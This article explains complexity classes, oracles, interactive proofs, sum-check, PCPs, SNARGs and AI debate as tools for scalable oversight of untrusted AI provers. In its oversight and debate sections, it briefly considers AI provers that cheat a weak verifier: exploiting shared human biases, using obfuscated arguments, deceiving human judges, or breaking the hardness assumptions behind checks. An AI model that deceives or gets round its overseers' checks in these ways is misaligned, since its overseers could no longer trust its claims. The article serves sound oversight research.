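# Computational complexity, interactive proofs and cryptography in AI alignment theory

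## Complexity classes, oracles and security definitions: what the reader needs first

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Cryptography builds on it, because a cipher is useful only if decrypting a message without the key is too hard for an eavesdropper. Researchers in both fields have long studied how a party with little computing power can rely on one with much more. For instance, a customer who sends a long calculation to a rented data centre wants to know that the answer is right without repeating the calculation. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, faces the same problem once a system is better at a task than the people who supervise it.

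Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks too long or too hard for the supervisor to check directly. A common way to train a model is to reward output that a person judges to be good. This is reasonable for a short summary but doubtful for a million lines of code, because the person may end up rewarding whatever looks right. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), frames the problem as one in which a trusted verifier with limited computing power must solve tasks by interacting with a more powerful but untrusted prover. The prover makes a claim and the verifier checks it. The institute hopes to learn from complexity theory when such supervision works, when it provably cannot, and how large its errors can be.

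### Complexity classes

A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this number prime?" asked of every whole number. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes never exceeds some polynomial in n, the length of the input, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time. P is the class of decision problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm, and primality is one of them. Theorists use "polynomial" as a rough definition of "efficient". Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, a survey of the field, concedes that at any practical size an algorithm taking 1.0000001ⁿ steps beats one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰. He defends the definition because a fixed number of polynomial-time procedures chained together still take polynomial time, and because most problems in P that people care about need only linear, quadratic or cubic time.

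NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is 3Sat. Its input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, where each condition requires at least one of up to three items to hold. The question is whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Suppose the variables are x, y and z, and we require that at least one be true, that at least one be false, and that x equal y. Setting x and y to true and z to false meets all three requirements. With 300 variables, a proposed setting is still easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰ settings to search, more than 10⁹⁰.

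Adding the condition that y equals z makes the formula unsatisfiable, because all three variables must then be equal, while one is true and another false. Deciding that a formula has no satisfying setting is a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short checkable proofs. Here, a no-answer means that the formula can be satisfied, and a satisfying setting proves it. One sentence was enough to prove this small formula unsatisfiable, but no known kind of proof stays short for all unsatisfiable formulas, and if NP ≠ coNP, as most theorists believe, none exists.

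NP covers problems of deciding whether *there is* a proof of some kind, and coNP covers problems of deciding whether something holds *for every* candidate. The polynomial hierarchy, PH, allows any fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". One example is deciding whether a given circuit has an equivalent with at most k gates, which means deciding whether there is a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the original for every input.

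PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length, however long the computation takes. It contains PH, since a machine can try the values of each variable one at a time, reusing the same memory. A typical example is deciding whether White has a winning strategy from a given position on an n-by-n chessboard, with a polynomial limit on the number of moves. White has one if there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a further move for White, and so on until White wins. A single line of play cannot prove this, because the proof would need an answer to everything Black might do.

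EXP lies above PSPACE and allows an algorithm exponential time. NEXP, above EXP, is a scaled-up NP in which the proof of a yes-answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. One example is deciding, given a program and a number t written in decimal, whether some string makes the program accept within t steps. A 40-digit t can exceed 10³⁹, so the string can be vastly longer than the input. The Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of classes, lists a more natural problem at least as hard as anything in NEXP, that of deciding which statements about the addition of real numbers are true.

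The classes nest:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

Mathematicians have proved every inclusion in this chain, but have shown very few of the classes to be different. P ≠ EXP, and hence P ≠ NEXP, because algorithms can provably solve more problems when given more time. A similar argument shows that NP ≠ NEXP. Since P ≠ EXP, at least one of P ≠ NP, NP ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ EXP must be true, but nobody knows which. Even P ≠ PSPACE is unproven. If P equalled NP, all of PH would collapse into P, but generalised chess might still be hard.

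Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson cites two polls by the computer scientist William Gasarch, in which respondents favored P ≠ NP by 61 to 9 in 2002 and by 126 to 9 in 2012. Aaronson's own best argument is that researchers have placed thousands of problems in P and shown thousands of others to be NP-complete, meaning that they are in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Any problem in both groups would prove P = NP, but no one has found one.

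### Oracles

An oracle is a black box that answers one kind of question in a single step. Theorists use oracles to compare problems, among other things. Suppose an oracle reports only whether a 3SAT formula has a satisfying assignment. If a formula with 300 variables is satisfiable, we can use the oracle to find a satisfying assignment. We ask whether one exists with the first variable set to false, fix that variable according to the answer, and repeat for each remaining variable. This takes 300 questions, whereas trying every assignment would take 2³⁰⁰ trials.

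We can also give every machine the same oracle and check which theorems still hold. A statement relativizes if it remains true for every oracle. Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P=NP question*, constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ, so no proof method that relativizes can settle whether P equals NP. Separating classes is much easier with a well-chosen oracle than without one. Aaronson, in *Doing my oracle duty*, compares the difference in difficulty to that between a master's or doctoral thesis and a Fields Medal. A separation that holds relative to some oracle is therefore weak evidence about computation without one.

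Alignment theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers queries. Nobody can write down the program by which a person decides that a summary is fair or a plan is safe, but we can ask the person and get an answer. A theorem that holds for every oracle therefore applies even without a theory of how people judge. The number of queries is also a sensible measure of how much human attention is used. However, theorists who use this model can't rely on results that do not relativize, meaning those that fail for some oracles. One of these is IP = PSPACE, the central theorem about interactive proofs.

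A more serious worry is that people make mistakes, often the same ones, whereas an oracle's answers are right by definition. If three judges each err independently on one question in ten, a majority vote errs on 2.8 per cent of questions. If they share a bias and err on the same questions, the majority errs on 10 per cent, no matter how many judges with the same bias are added. AISI describes human biases as highly correlated across time and across judges, and lists as an open problem whether a protocol can block oracle queries that exploit them.

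### Hard inputs and random inputs

Everything so far concerns the worst case. An algorithm solves 3Sat only if it is right on every formula, and P ≠ NP would mean only that each fast algorithm fails on some formulas, perhaps very rare ones. Cryptographers need average-case claims, which concern inputs drawn from a stated distribution, because a cipher that resists attack for only one key in a million is worthless. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, point out that a decision problem can be hard on particular inputs and easy on most, so they strengthen their notion of security.

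A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Michael Rabin's encryption function is a good candidate. It uses a number n, the product of two large secret primes, and maps each x to the remainder when x² is divided by n. Suppose an algorithm could find a square root for one in a hundred of the resulting numbers. To factor n, we would pick a random i, square it, and give the algorithm the remainder. Every such number has four square roots, and the algorithm can't tell which one we picked, so half of its answers will be neither i nor −i. The difference between such an answer and i shares a factor with n. For example, if n = 15 and i = 2, the input is 4. If the algorithm returns 7, which also squares to 4, then 7 − 2 = 5 is a factor of 15. Each try has about a one in two hundred chance of success, so a few hundred tries should factor n. Anyone who can invert the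 function on 1 per cent of inputs can therefore factor n, and can then use the factors to invert the function on every input.

That guarantee covers random inputs, and messages are not random. English sentences, coded as numbers, make up a vanishingly small fraction of the numbers below n. A box that inverted the function only for those numbers would decrypt the messages but would not help anyone factor n, because a random i would almost never encode a sentence.

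Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because anyone can check a proposed inverse by computing the function forwards, so if P equalled NP, every such function would be easy to invert. Nobody knows whether the converse holds, since P ≠ NP might be true even if every candidate were easy to invert on typical inputs. Cryptographers therefore rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. Such assumptions can turn out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic both claim that their AI systems have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about 3Sat that is stronger than P ≠ NP, though nobody had independently verified the proofs when NDTV published *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

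### How a security definition works

Many definitions in cryptography use a test, which is an algorithm that receives a sample and outputs 0 or 1. If a test outputs 1 on 53 per cent of samples from one distribution and on 50 per cent of samples from another, its advantage in telling them apart is 0.03. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has negligible advantage, which means that as the key grows, the advantage falls below 1/p for every polynomial p in the key's length.

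*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) turns the vague requirement that nobody should learn anything from the ciphertext into a definition of secrecy that an encryption scheme can be proved to meet. The definition begins with the adversary's powers. The adversary listens to the line without tampering, has the public encryption key, knows how likely each message is, sees the ciphertext, and can carry out any computation of polynomial size.

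The next step is a game in which the adversary picks a function f of the message, such as the whole message, its last bit, or whether the word "sell" occurs in it. A referee draws a message at random, encrypts it and gives the adversary the ciphertext. The adversary wins if it names the value of f for that message.

The definition still needs a bound on the adversary's chance of winning. That bound cannot be zero, because some guesses are good even without the ciphertext. If seven messages in ten are "buy" and the rest "sell", an adversary who always answers "buy" wins 70 per cent of the time. Goldwasser and Micali therefore take the best blind guess as the baseline. A scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary who sees the ciphertext beats that baseline by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/p for any polynomial p as the key lengthens. In the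 example, seeing the ciphertext may raise the 70 per cent by only such an amount.

No scheme that always encrypts a message in the same way can satisfy this. The encryption key is public, so the adversary can encrypt "buy" and "sell" and see which one matches. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme uses fresh randomness for every bit. The public key consists of n, again a product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo n (no square leaves remainder y when divided by n) but passes the quick test that detects two thirds of the non-squares. To send a 0, the sender picks a random x with no factor in common with n and sends x² modulo n; to send a 1, the sender sends yx² modulo n instead. With n = 15 and y = 2, a 0 becomes 1 or 4 and a 1 becomes 2 or 8. If the ciphertext is 8, the receiver, who knows that 15 is 3 × 5, divides it by 3 and gets remainder 2, which is not a square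 modulo 3, so the bit was a 1. The two sets of ciphertexts don't overlap, so a listener with unlimited time could always tell them apart. For large n, however, nobody who lacks the factors has an efficient way to do this.

The security proof turns a supposed attack into an algorithm for that number problem. Suppose a test distinguishes encryptions of two 100-bit messages with advantage 0.1. If we change one message into the other a bit at a time, the test's rate of outputting 1 shifts by 0.1 over at most 100 steps, so at least one step shifts it by at least 0.001. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. We put a number that may or may not be a square in that bit's position, encrypt the remaining bits normally and run the test. Its output predicts whether the number is a square slightly better than a coin toss. An efficient attack would therefore give an efficient way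 to beat guessing on a problem that Gauss discussed in 1801 and that number theorists still cannot solve quickly. The proof gives no protection if the problem turns out to be easy.

Strictly, the argument establishes a differently worded property, that an efficient adversary cannot find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart. Goldwasser and Micali prove that this implies semantic security. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) shows that their two definitions and a third by Andrew Yao are essentially equivalent, which is some reason to think that the definitions capture secrecy and not an accident of wording. The definitions cover only adversaries who listen, not those who can alter traffic. An adversary who can alter traffic can flip any bit of a message encrypted with this scheme without reading it, because multiplying a ciphertext by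 y turns an encrypted 0 into an encrypted 1 and the reverse.

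## Interactive proofs: how a weak verifier checks a strong prover

Goldwasser and Micali defined secrecy by specifying what an adversary may do and bounding how often it can succeed. With Charles Rackoff, they then defined proof the same way, treating the prover as the possible adversary. A proof in NP is a text that the verifier reads alone. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) compares such texts to proofs "written down in a book", and interactive proofs to proofs "explained in class", where listeners can ask questions at the crucial points. A proof in a book is harder to write because the author has to answer every possible question in advance.

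### Completeness, soundness and coin tosses

In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier share an input and exchange messages. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier runs in polynomial time, can toss coins, and finally accepts or rejects. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) sets two conditions. Completeness means that if the statement is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts except with negligible probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with at most negligible probability, whatever strategy the prover follows. IP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have such proofs. Many definitions require only that the verifier accept true statements with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. This gives the same class, because the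 verifier can repeat the protocol and go with the majority.

The number problem behind Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme gives an example. Suppose the prover wants to show that y is not a square modulo n. The verifier picks a random x with no factor in common with n and tosses a coin. It sends x² modulo n for heads and yx² modulo n for tails, and the prover must say how the coin landed. With n = 15 and y = 2, as in the encryption example, the two sets of messages don't overlap, so the prover is always right. If y were 4, which is a square, heads and tails would each produce 1 and 4 equally often, and the prover could only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

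The verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin flips, so it can check a prover without trusting it or knowing how it works. Without coin flips, interaction would add nothing, because the prover could predict every question and send the whole conversation as a single text, which is a proof in NP.

László Babai independently proposed a version in which the prover, Merlin, sees each coin toss of the verifier, Arthur. The example above fails under that rule because Merlin would see the coin. However, Goldwasser and Sipser proved that every problem with a hidden-coin proof also has a public-coin proof that needs at most two extra messages. Babai and Moran (1988) note that in both versions, a third party who reads the transcript afterwards cannot know that the coins were random, so a proof that convinced the verifier may convince nobody else.

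### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check is a public-coin protocol for checking the sum of a polynomial's values over every assignment of 0 or 1 to its variables. Take g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y and work modulo 17, keeping only remainders after division by 17. The four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 3, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 6, so the sum is 10. The prover claims this sum, and the verifier must check it without adding up the values.

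The prover first keeps x as a variable X and sums over y. This gives g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + (3X + 3), so its first message is 4X + 3. The verifier checks that the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, which they do, since 3 + 7 = 10. It then sends the prover a random number from 0 to 16, say 5, as a challenge. At 5 the line has the value 23, which is 6 modulo 17. This reduces the claim about four values to a claim about two, that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 6 modulo 17.

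The prover now sends g(5,Y) = 13Y + 5. The verifier checks that 5 + 18 = 23, which is again 6 modulo 17, and sends a second random challenge, 4. The prover's polynomial equals 57 at Y = 4, which is 6 modulo 17. The verifier then uses g for the first time and computes g(5,4) = 5 + 40 + 12 = 57. The two values agree, so it accepts. It has evaluated g once instead of four times, and with 300 variables it would still need only one evaluation instead of 2³⁰⁰.

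Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. The true line, 4X + 3, would fail the first check, so the prover must send a different one, such as 5X + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 8. Two different lines agree at one point at most. These two agree at 0, so unless the challenge is 0, the prover is left with another false claim. If the challenge is 5, for instance, it must defend the claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 11, when the true value is 6. It must then send another false line, which agrees with the true one for at most one of the 17 possible challenges. If neither challenge falls on a point of agreement, the prover's last claimed value differs from g at the chosen point, and the verifier rejects. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/17 + 1/17 = 2/17, or 11.8 per cent. The best cheating strategy comes close to this bound, succeeding with probability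 33/289, or 11.4 per cent. Ten independent runs reduce the bound to about one in two billion.

This check works only if the prover doesn't know the challenge when it sends its line. If it knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 2X + 13. The values at 0 and 1 are 13 and 15, which add up to 28, or 11 modulo 17, as the false claim requires. The value at 5 is 6 modulo 17, which is correct, so the prover could answer honestly from then on and the verifier would accept.

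The same argument works for larger polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. With n variables, degree at most d in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p. According to the lecture notes *The Sum-Check Protocol*, the verifier's work is polynomial in n, d and the number of digits in p. Using a larger prime therefore adds little work and makes the verifier much less likely to accept a false claim.

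### From formulas to PSPACE

Arithmetization links sums to logic by translating formulas into arithmetic. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The small formula used earlier to illustrate 3Sat required that at least one of x, y and z be true, that at least one be false, and that x equal y. These three conditions become 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z), 1 − xyz and 1 − x − y + 2xy. Their product is 1 at every setting that meets all the conditions and 0 at every other, so its sum over 0/1 inputs counts the satisfying settings, of which there are two. If we add the condition that y equal z, the sum falls to 0.

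The claim "this formula is unsatisfiable" has now become "this sum is 0", which sum-check can handle. The prime must exceed 2ⁿ so that a positive count cannot equal 0 modulo the prime. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 conditions, no variable has degree above 1,000, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 10⁻⁸⁴. Every problem in coNP therefore has an interactive proof, although most theorists think that some of these problems have no short written proof.

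Few expected this, and Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs. In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall a general belief that IP was not much larger than NP. Their protocol checks the permanent of a table of 0s and 1s, which counts the ways to choose one entry from each row and each column so that every chosen entry is 1. This kind of counting is enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy (PH), so all of these problems have interactive proofs. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, later replaced the permanent with the formula version above.

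*IP = PSPACE* (Mittmann, 2006) dates the result for PH to 13 December 1989 and Shamir's extension to PSPACE to 26 December. A PSPACE problem, such as n-by-n chess with a polynomial limit on the number of moves, becomes a formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. "For every x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" becomes the "or" of the two values. Each of these steps multiplies two polynomials and can double the degree in the remaining variables, so after 300 steps the messages could be too long for the verifier to read.

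Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, kept the degree low by adding dummy variables to the formula, so that at most one "for every" comes between a variable's introduction and any use of it, as SLMath's *IP for PSPACE* (2023) describes it. In Alexander Shen's method, the prover instead replaces every higher power of x with x. This doesn't change any value at 0 or 1, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and extra rounds let the verifier check the replacement.

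The converse is easier to prove. A machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, one at a time, taking the best of the prover's possible messages and the average over the verifier's coin flips. This gives the highest acceptance probability any prover could achieve, so every problem in IP is in PSPACE, and the two classes are equal.

The protocol needs at least one round for each variable. Babai and Moran show that protocols with any fixed number of messages can be reduced to two messages, and that if every problem in coNP had such a protocol, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Most theorists think a collapse is unlikely, so the number of rounds probably has to grow with the size of the problem.

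### What goes wrong with an oracle

At the end of sum-check, the verifier needs the value of the polynomial at a random point such as (5, 4). It can compute this easily if it has the formula. But suppose one of the conditions is A(x, y), where A is an oracle. The oracle answers only at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the verifier can't use it to get a value at (5, 4). Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization* (2008), identify this as the step that fails.

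We could try to give A a value there. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with A on the four 0/1 inputs, and modulo 17 its value at (5, 4) is

12·A(0,0) + A(0,1) + 2·A(1,0) + 3·A(1,1).

The value of this expression depends on every answer, so the verifier has to ask for all four. If the oracle's questions are 300 bits long, the verifier may have to ask 2³⁰⁰ of them. It could ask the prover for the value instead, but nothing would stop the prover from lying.

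No cleverer protocol avoids this. Consider the claim that an oracle answers "no" to every string of n bits. If the claim is true, an honest prover persuades the verifier. The verifier has time for only polynomially many queries, so it almost never asks about at least one of the 2ⁿ strings. Change the oracle's answer on that string to "yes". The claim is now false, but a prover who sends the same messages will still persuade the verifier nearly every time. Fortnow reports in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Sipser constructed such an oracle in 1986, relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof. The theorem that IP = PSPACE therefore does not relativize.

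Complexity theorists have disagreed about which part of the proof fails to relativize. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani pointed to local checkability, the fact that one can check the record of an ordinary computation a few symbols at a time. Fortnow replied that local checkability does relativize if machines have reasonable access to the oracle, and he pointed instead to the algebra. He showed that IP = PSPACE remains true for oracles with the right algebraic structure, however complex those oracles are. Aaronson and Wigderson made this a general fix by letting the verifier query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle to inputs beyond 0 and 1.

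That repair is of little use when the oracle represents human judgement, because nobody can ask a person about the input (5, 4). *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes AISI's alignment team as saying that an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. AI debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover who argues the other side, while *How to Avoid Debate* restricts the computation or the oracle.

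### Multi-prover proofs, PCPs and delegation

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers who cannot communicate, much as detectives question suspects in separate rooms. The separation helps the verifier even if the provers agreed on a story beforehand and all of them are lying. A lone prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, but a prover who sees only one question has to answer as if from a fixed table. The verifier can therefore check a few entries of a table too large for it to read. MIP is the class of problems with such proofs. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, so the provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of claims whose written proofs are exponentially long. This theorem does not relativize either.

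In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the prover writes out the whole proof before the verifier tosses any coins, and the verifier then reads a few randomly chosen bits. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and it accepts any purported proof of a false statement with probability at most 1/2. Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved that every problem in NP has PCPs in which the number of bits read is constant, however long the proof, a theorem Fortnow calls "surprising and powerful". Repeating the check twenty times brings the error below one in a million. Spot checks work much less well on an ordinary proof, where a single bad line among a million is easy to miss. A PCP uses an encoding that spreads the effect of any error across the text. Fortnow shows that the theorem, too, fails relative to some oracle, even if the verifier may read nᵏ bits of the proof for any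 fixed k.

In all these theorems the honest prover may need exponential time, so they barely apply to a customer who rents a data centre. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than the prover. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built one for computations laid out as layers of logic gates. The prover starts with a claim about the output layer, and sum-check reduces it to a claim about a random point of a polynomial that encodes the layer below. The prover and verifier repeat this until they reach the input, where the verifier can do the last check itself. For circuits with a sufficiently regular description, the verifier's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the number of layers. If a computation has a 10,000-bit input and 100 layers of a million gates each, the verifier's work depends mainly on the 10,000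 and the 100, and only weakly on the total of 100 million gates. The saving is large when many processors can share the computation, and small when it is a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

### Statistical and computational soundness

The bound of 2/17 in sum-check comes from counting the points where two lines meet, so extra computing power does not help a cheating prover. Chen and colleagues call this statistical soundness. Computational soundness is weaker, because it protects the verifier only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time. Cryptographers call a protocol with only computational soundness an "argument" and reserve the word "proof" for one with statistical soundness.

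The weaker guarantee allows very short messages. In a construction by Joe Kilian, the prover writes out a PCP and compresses it with a hash function, which maps long strings to short ones. It hashes the pieces of the PCP, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short string is left, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier then names a few positions in the PCP. For each one, the prover sends the bit and the hashes that connect it to the short string. If the PCP has 2³⁰ pieces and each hash is 32 bytes long, that is 30 hashes, or about one kilobyte, per position. To change a bit after the verifier names the positions, the prover would need two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are more long strings than short ones, but the verifier relies on the prover being unable to find any.

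Silvio Micali removed the interaction by having the prover compute the verifier's challenges as a hash of its own message. The result is a SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument), one short message that anyone can check later. This also answers Babai and Moran's worry about third parties, if the hash behaves enough like random coins. Guan, Kalai and colleagues report in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) that SNARGs are the proof systems used in practice, notably in blockchains.

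Guan and colleagues are wary of using SNARGs to supervise AI. Standard SNARGs do not cover computations that call an oracle, and their soundness rests on unproved assumptions, some of which designers chose for speed. The paper cites the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a further AI-discovered result that is still under review. If the disproof holds, the second result gives a much faster attack on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, another common basis for cryptography. Neither result would by itself produce two inputs with the same hash. But a SNARG is sound only if the prover cannot break the assumption behind it, and a prover that is much better at mathematics than its verifier might break that assumption before the verifier knows it can be broken.

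## AI debate and the class PSPACE

A prover that is much stronger than its verifier may find ways to cheat that the verifier cannot foresee. One remedy is to add a second, equally strong prover that wins by exposing the first one's cheating. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

### The game

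Two AI debaters receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one. In training, a model plays against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

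Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each reply deals only with the point in dispute, not with everything that matters about the two places, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both sides argue well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two professionals helps an amateur guess which of them is stronger. This works only if a debater loses as soon as the opponent refutes one of its points, even if its other points were good.

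The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty should be the best strategy, because a lie gives the opponent a way to win. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

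### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

To analyse the game, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The debate then amounts to what Goldberg calls the formula game in the lecture slides *Computational Complexity* (2022). The players take turns setting the variables of a formula. Alice sets those that follow "there is" and tries to make the formula true, while Bob sets those that follow "for every" and tries to make it false.

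One example is the claim that there is an x such that, for every y, both "x or y" and "x or not y" hold. Alice moves first. If she sets x to true, both conditions hold whatever Bob does, so she wins and the claim is true. If she sets x to false, she loses, because Bob can break the first condition by making y false or the second by making y true. The judge only has to check the two conditions for the values the players chose.

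The order of moves matters. "There is an x such that, for every y, x equals y" is false, since Bob can choose the opposite of Alice's value. If Bob moves first, Alice can copy him, so "for every y, there is an x that equals y" is true.

Extra moves let the judge settle harder questions. With no debaters, the judge can solve the problems in P. If Alice may send one message, the judge can check it as a proof and so solve the problems in NP. If Bob may reply, debate reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For example, to decide whether a circuit has an equivalent with at most k gates, Alice presents a circuit of that size, Bob looks for an input on which it differs from the original, and the judge runs both circuits on that input. With n moves, debate reaches level n, and if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it reaches PSPACE. Irving and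 colleagues compare training a model on human answers to P, and training it on human approval of its own answers to NP.

To see why debate covers all of PSPACE, suppose a machine solves a problem with 300 bits of memory. Its memory has at most 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so a machine still running after 2³⁰⁰ steps has repeated a state and will never stop. Alice claims that the machine reaches "yes" within that many steps. She states what the memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this on the half he picked, and after 300 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's original claim is true, she can win by reporting the real contents every time. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, so Bob can win by picking a false half each round.

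The theorem in *AI safety via debate* covers only this direction. The proof of the converse is similar to the one for interactive proofs. A machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible debate. It counts a position where Alice moves as a win for her if at least one of her moves leads to a win, and a position where Bob moves as a win for her only if all of his moves lead to a win for her. Debate with a polynomial-time judge therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

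A single prover can also convince a verifier of any claim in PSPACE, but only with the help of coin tosses and algebra. In debate, Bob's challenges replace both. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She says that four are below 8, which is true, and that three are from 8 to 15, where there are only two, 11 and 13. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes 12 to 15. She claims one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15, and Bob disputes the last pair. Alice must now claim that 14 or 15 is prime, and the judge can easily check that neither is. If the judge had instead chosen each half by tossing a coin, it would have reached her false claim about a single number only one time in 16, and almost never with numbers up to 2³⁰⁰.

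Bob can pick the right half only if he knows the true counts, and finding them may take exponential time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list computationally unlimited debaters among the unrealistic features of the 2018 model. Real debaters may face obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can find.

Randomness causes a separate problem. Suppose Alice and Bob debate the outcome of a simulation in which every step includes a coin toss. Alice could report heads every time. Each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob has no false step to point to, even though the full sequence is extremely unlikely. The theorem still holds if the tosses are fixed in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. They describe the comparison with complexity classes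 as an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Earlier games in complexity theory

Complexity theorists had studied such games for decades. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), described a machine that branches as it computes. At some steps it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all of them do. These two kinds of step correspond to Alice's and Bob's moves, respectively. *Alternation* proves that such a machine running in polynomial time solves exactly the problems that an ordinary machine solves with polynomial memory. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, credit Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer with describing PSPACE as the class of two-player games of polynomial length in which both players see everything.

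Refereed games add a judge who can toss coins and hide information, for example by questioning one player privately. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that such a judge can decide every problem in EXP, a class that most theorists think is larger than PSPACE. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, their proof builds on the technique of turning formulas into polynomials, and Koller and Megiddo showed that these games cannot decide problems outside EXP. The extra power depends on secrecy, because *Class Description*, a copy of an entry in the Complexity Zoo, states that the class shrinks to PSPACE if the players can see the judge's coins.

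*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) shows that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of a debate between two players, however long the debate is. The players write their moves in an error-correcting code. At the end, the player arguing for "yes" adds a probabilistically checkable proof that a judge who had read everything would have ruled for "yes", or that the opponent encoded its moves badly. The judge then spot-checks this proof and the moves.

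### When the judge is a black box

The theorem that debate decides exactly PSPACE relativizes, meaning that it still holds when every machine involved can query the same oracle. If a step of the disputed computation queries the oracle, the judge can check that step by making the same query. The machine that goes through every possible debate can make these queries too. The sum-check protocol is different because its verifier eventually needs the value of a polynomial at a point such as (5, 4), where an oracle is undefined.

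One earlier example was the claim that an oracle answers "no" to every n-bit string. No single prover can prove this to an efficient verifier. In a debate, if the claim is false, Bob can refute it by naming a string for which the answer is "yes", and the judge can check this with one query to the oracle. Similarly, if Alice wrongly says that nothing in a 1,000-page contract harms the buyer, Bob can point to a harmful clause for a lawyer to read.

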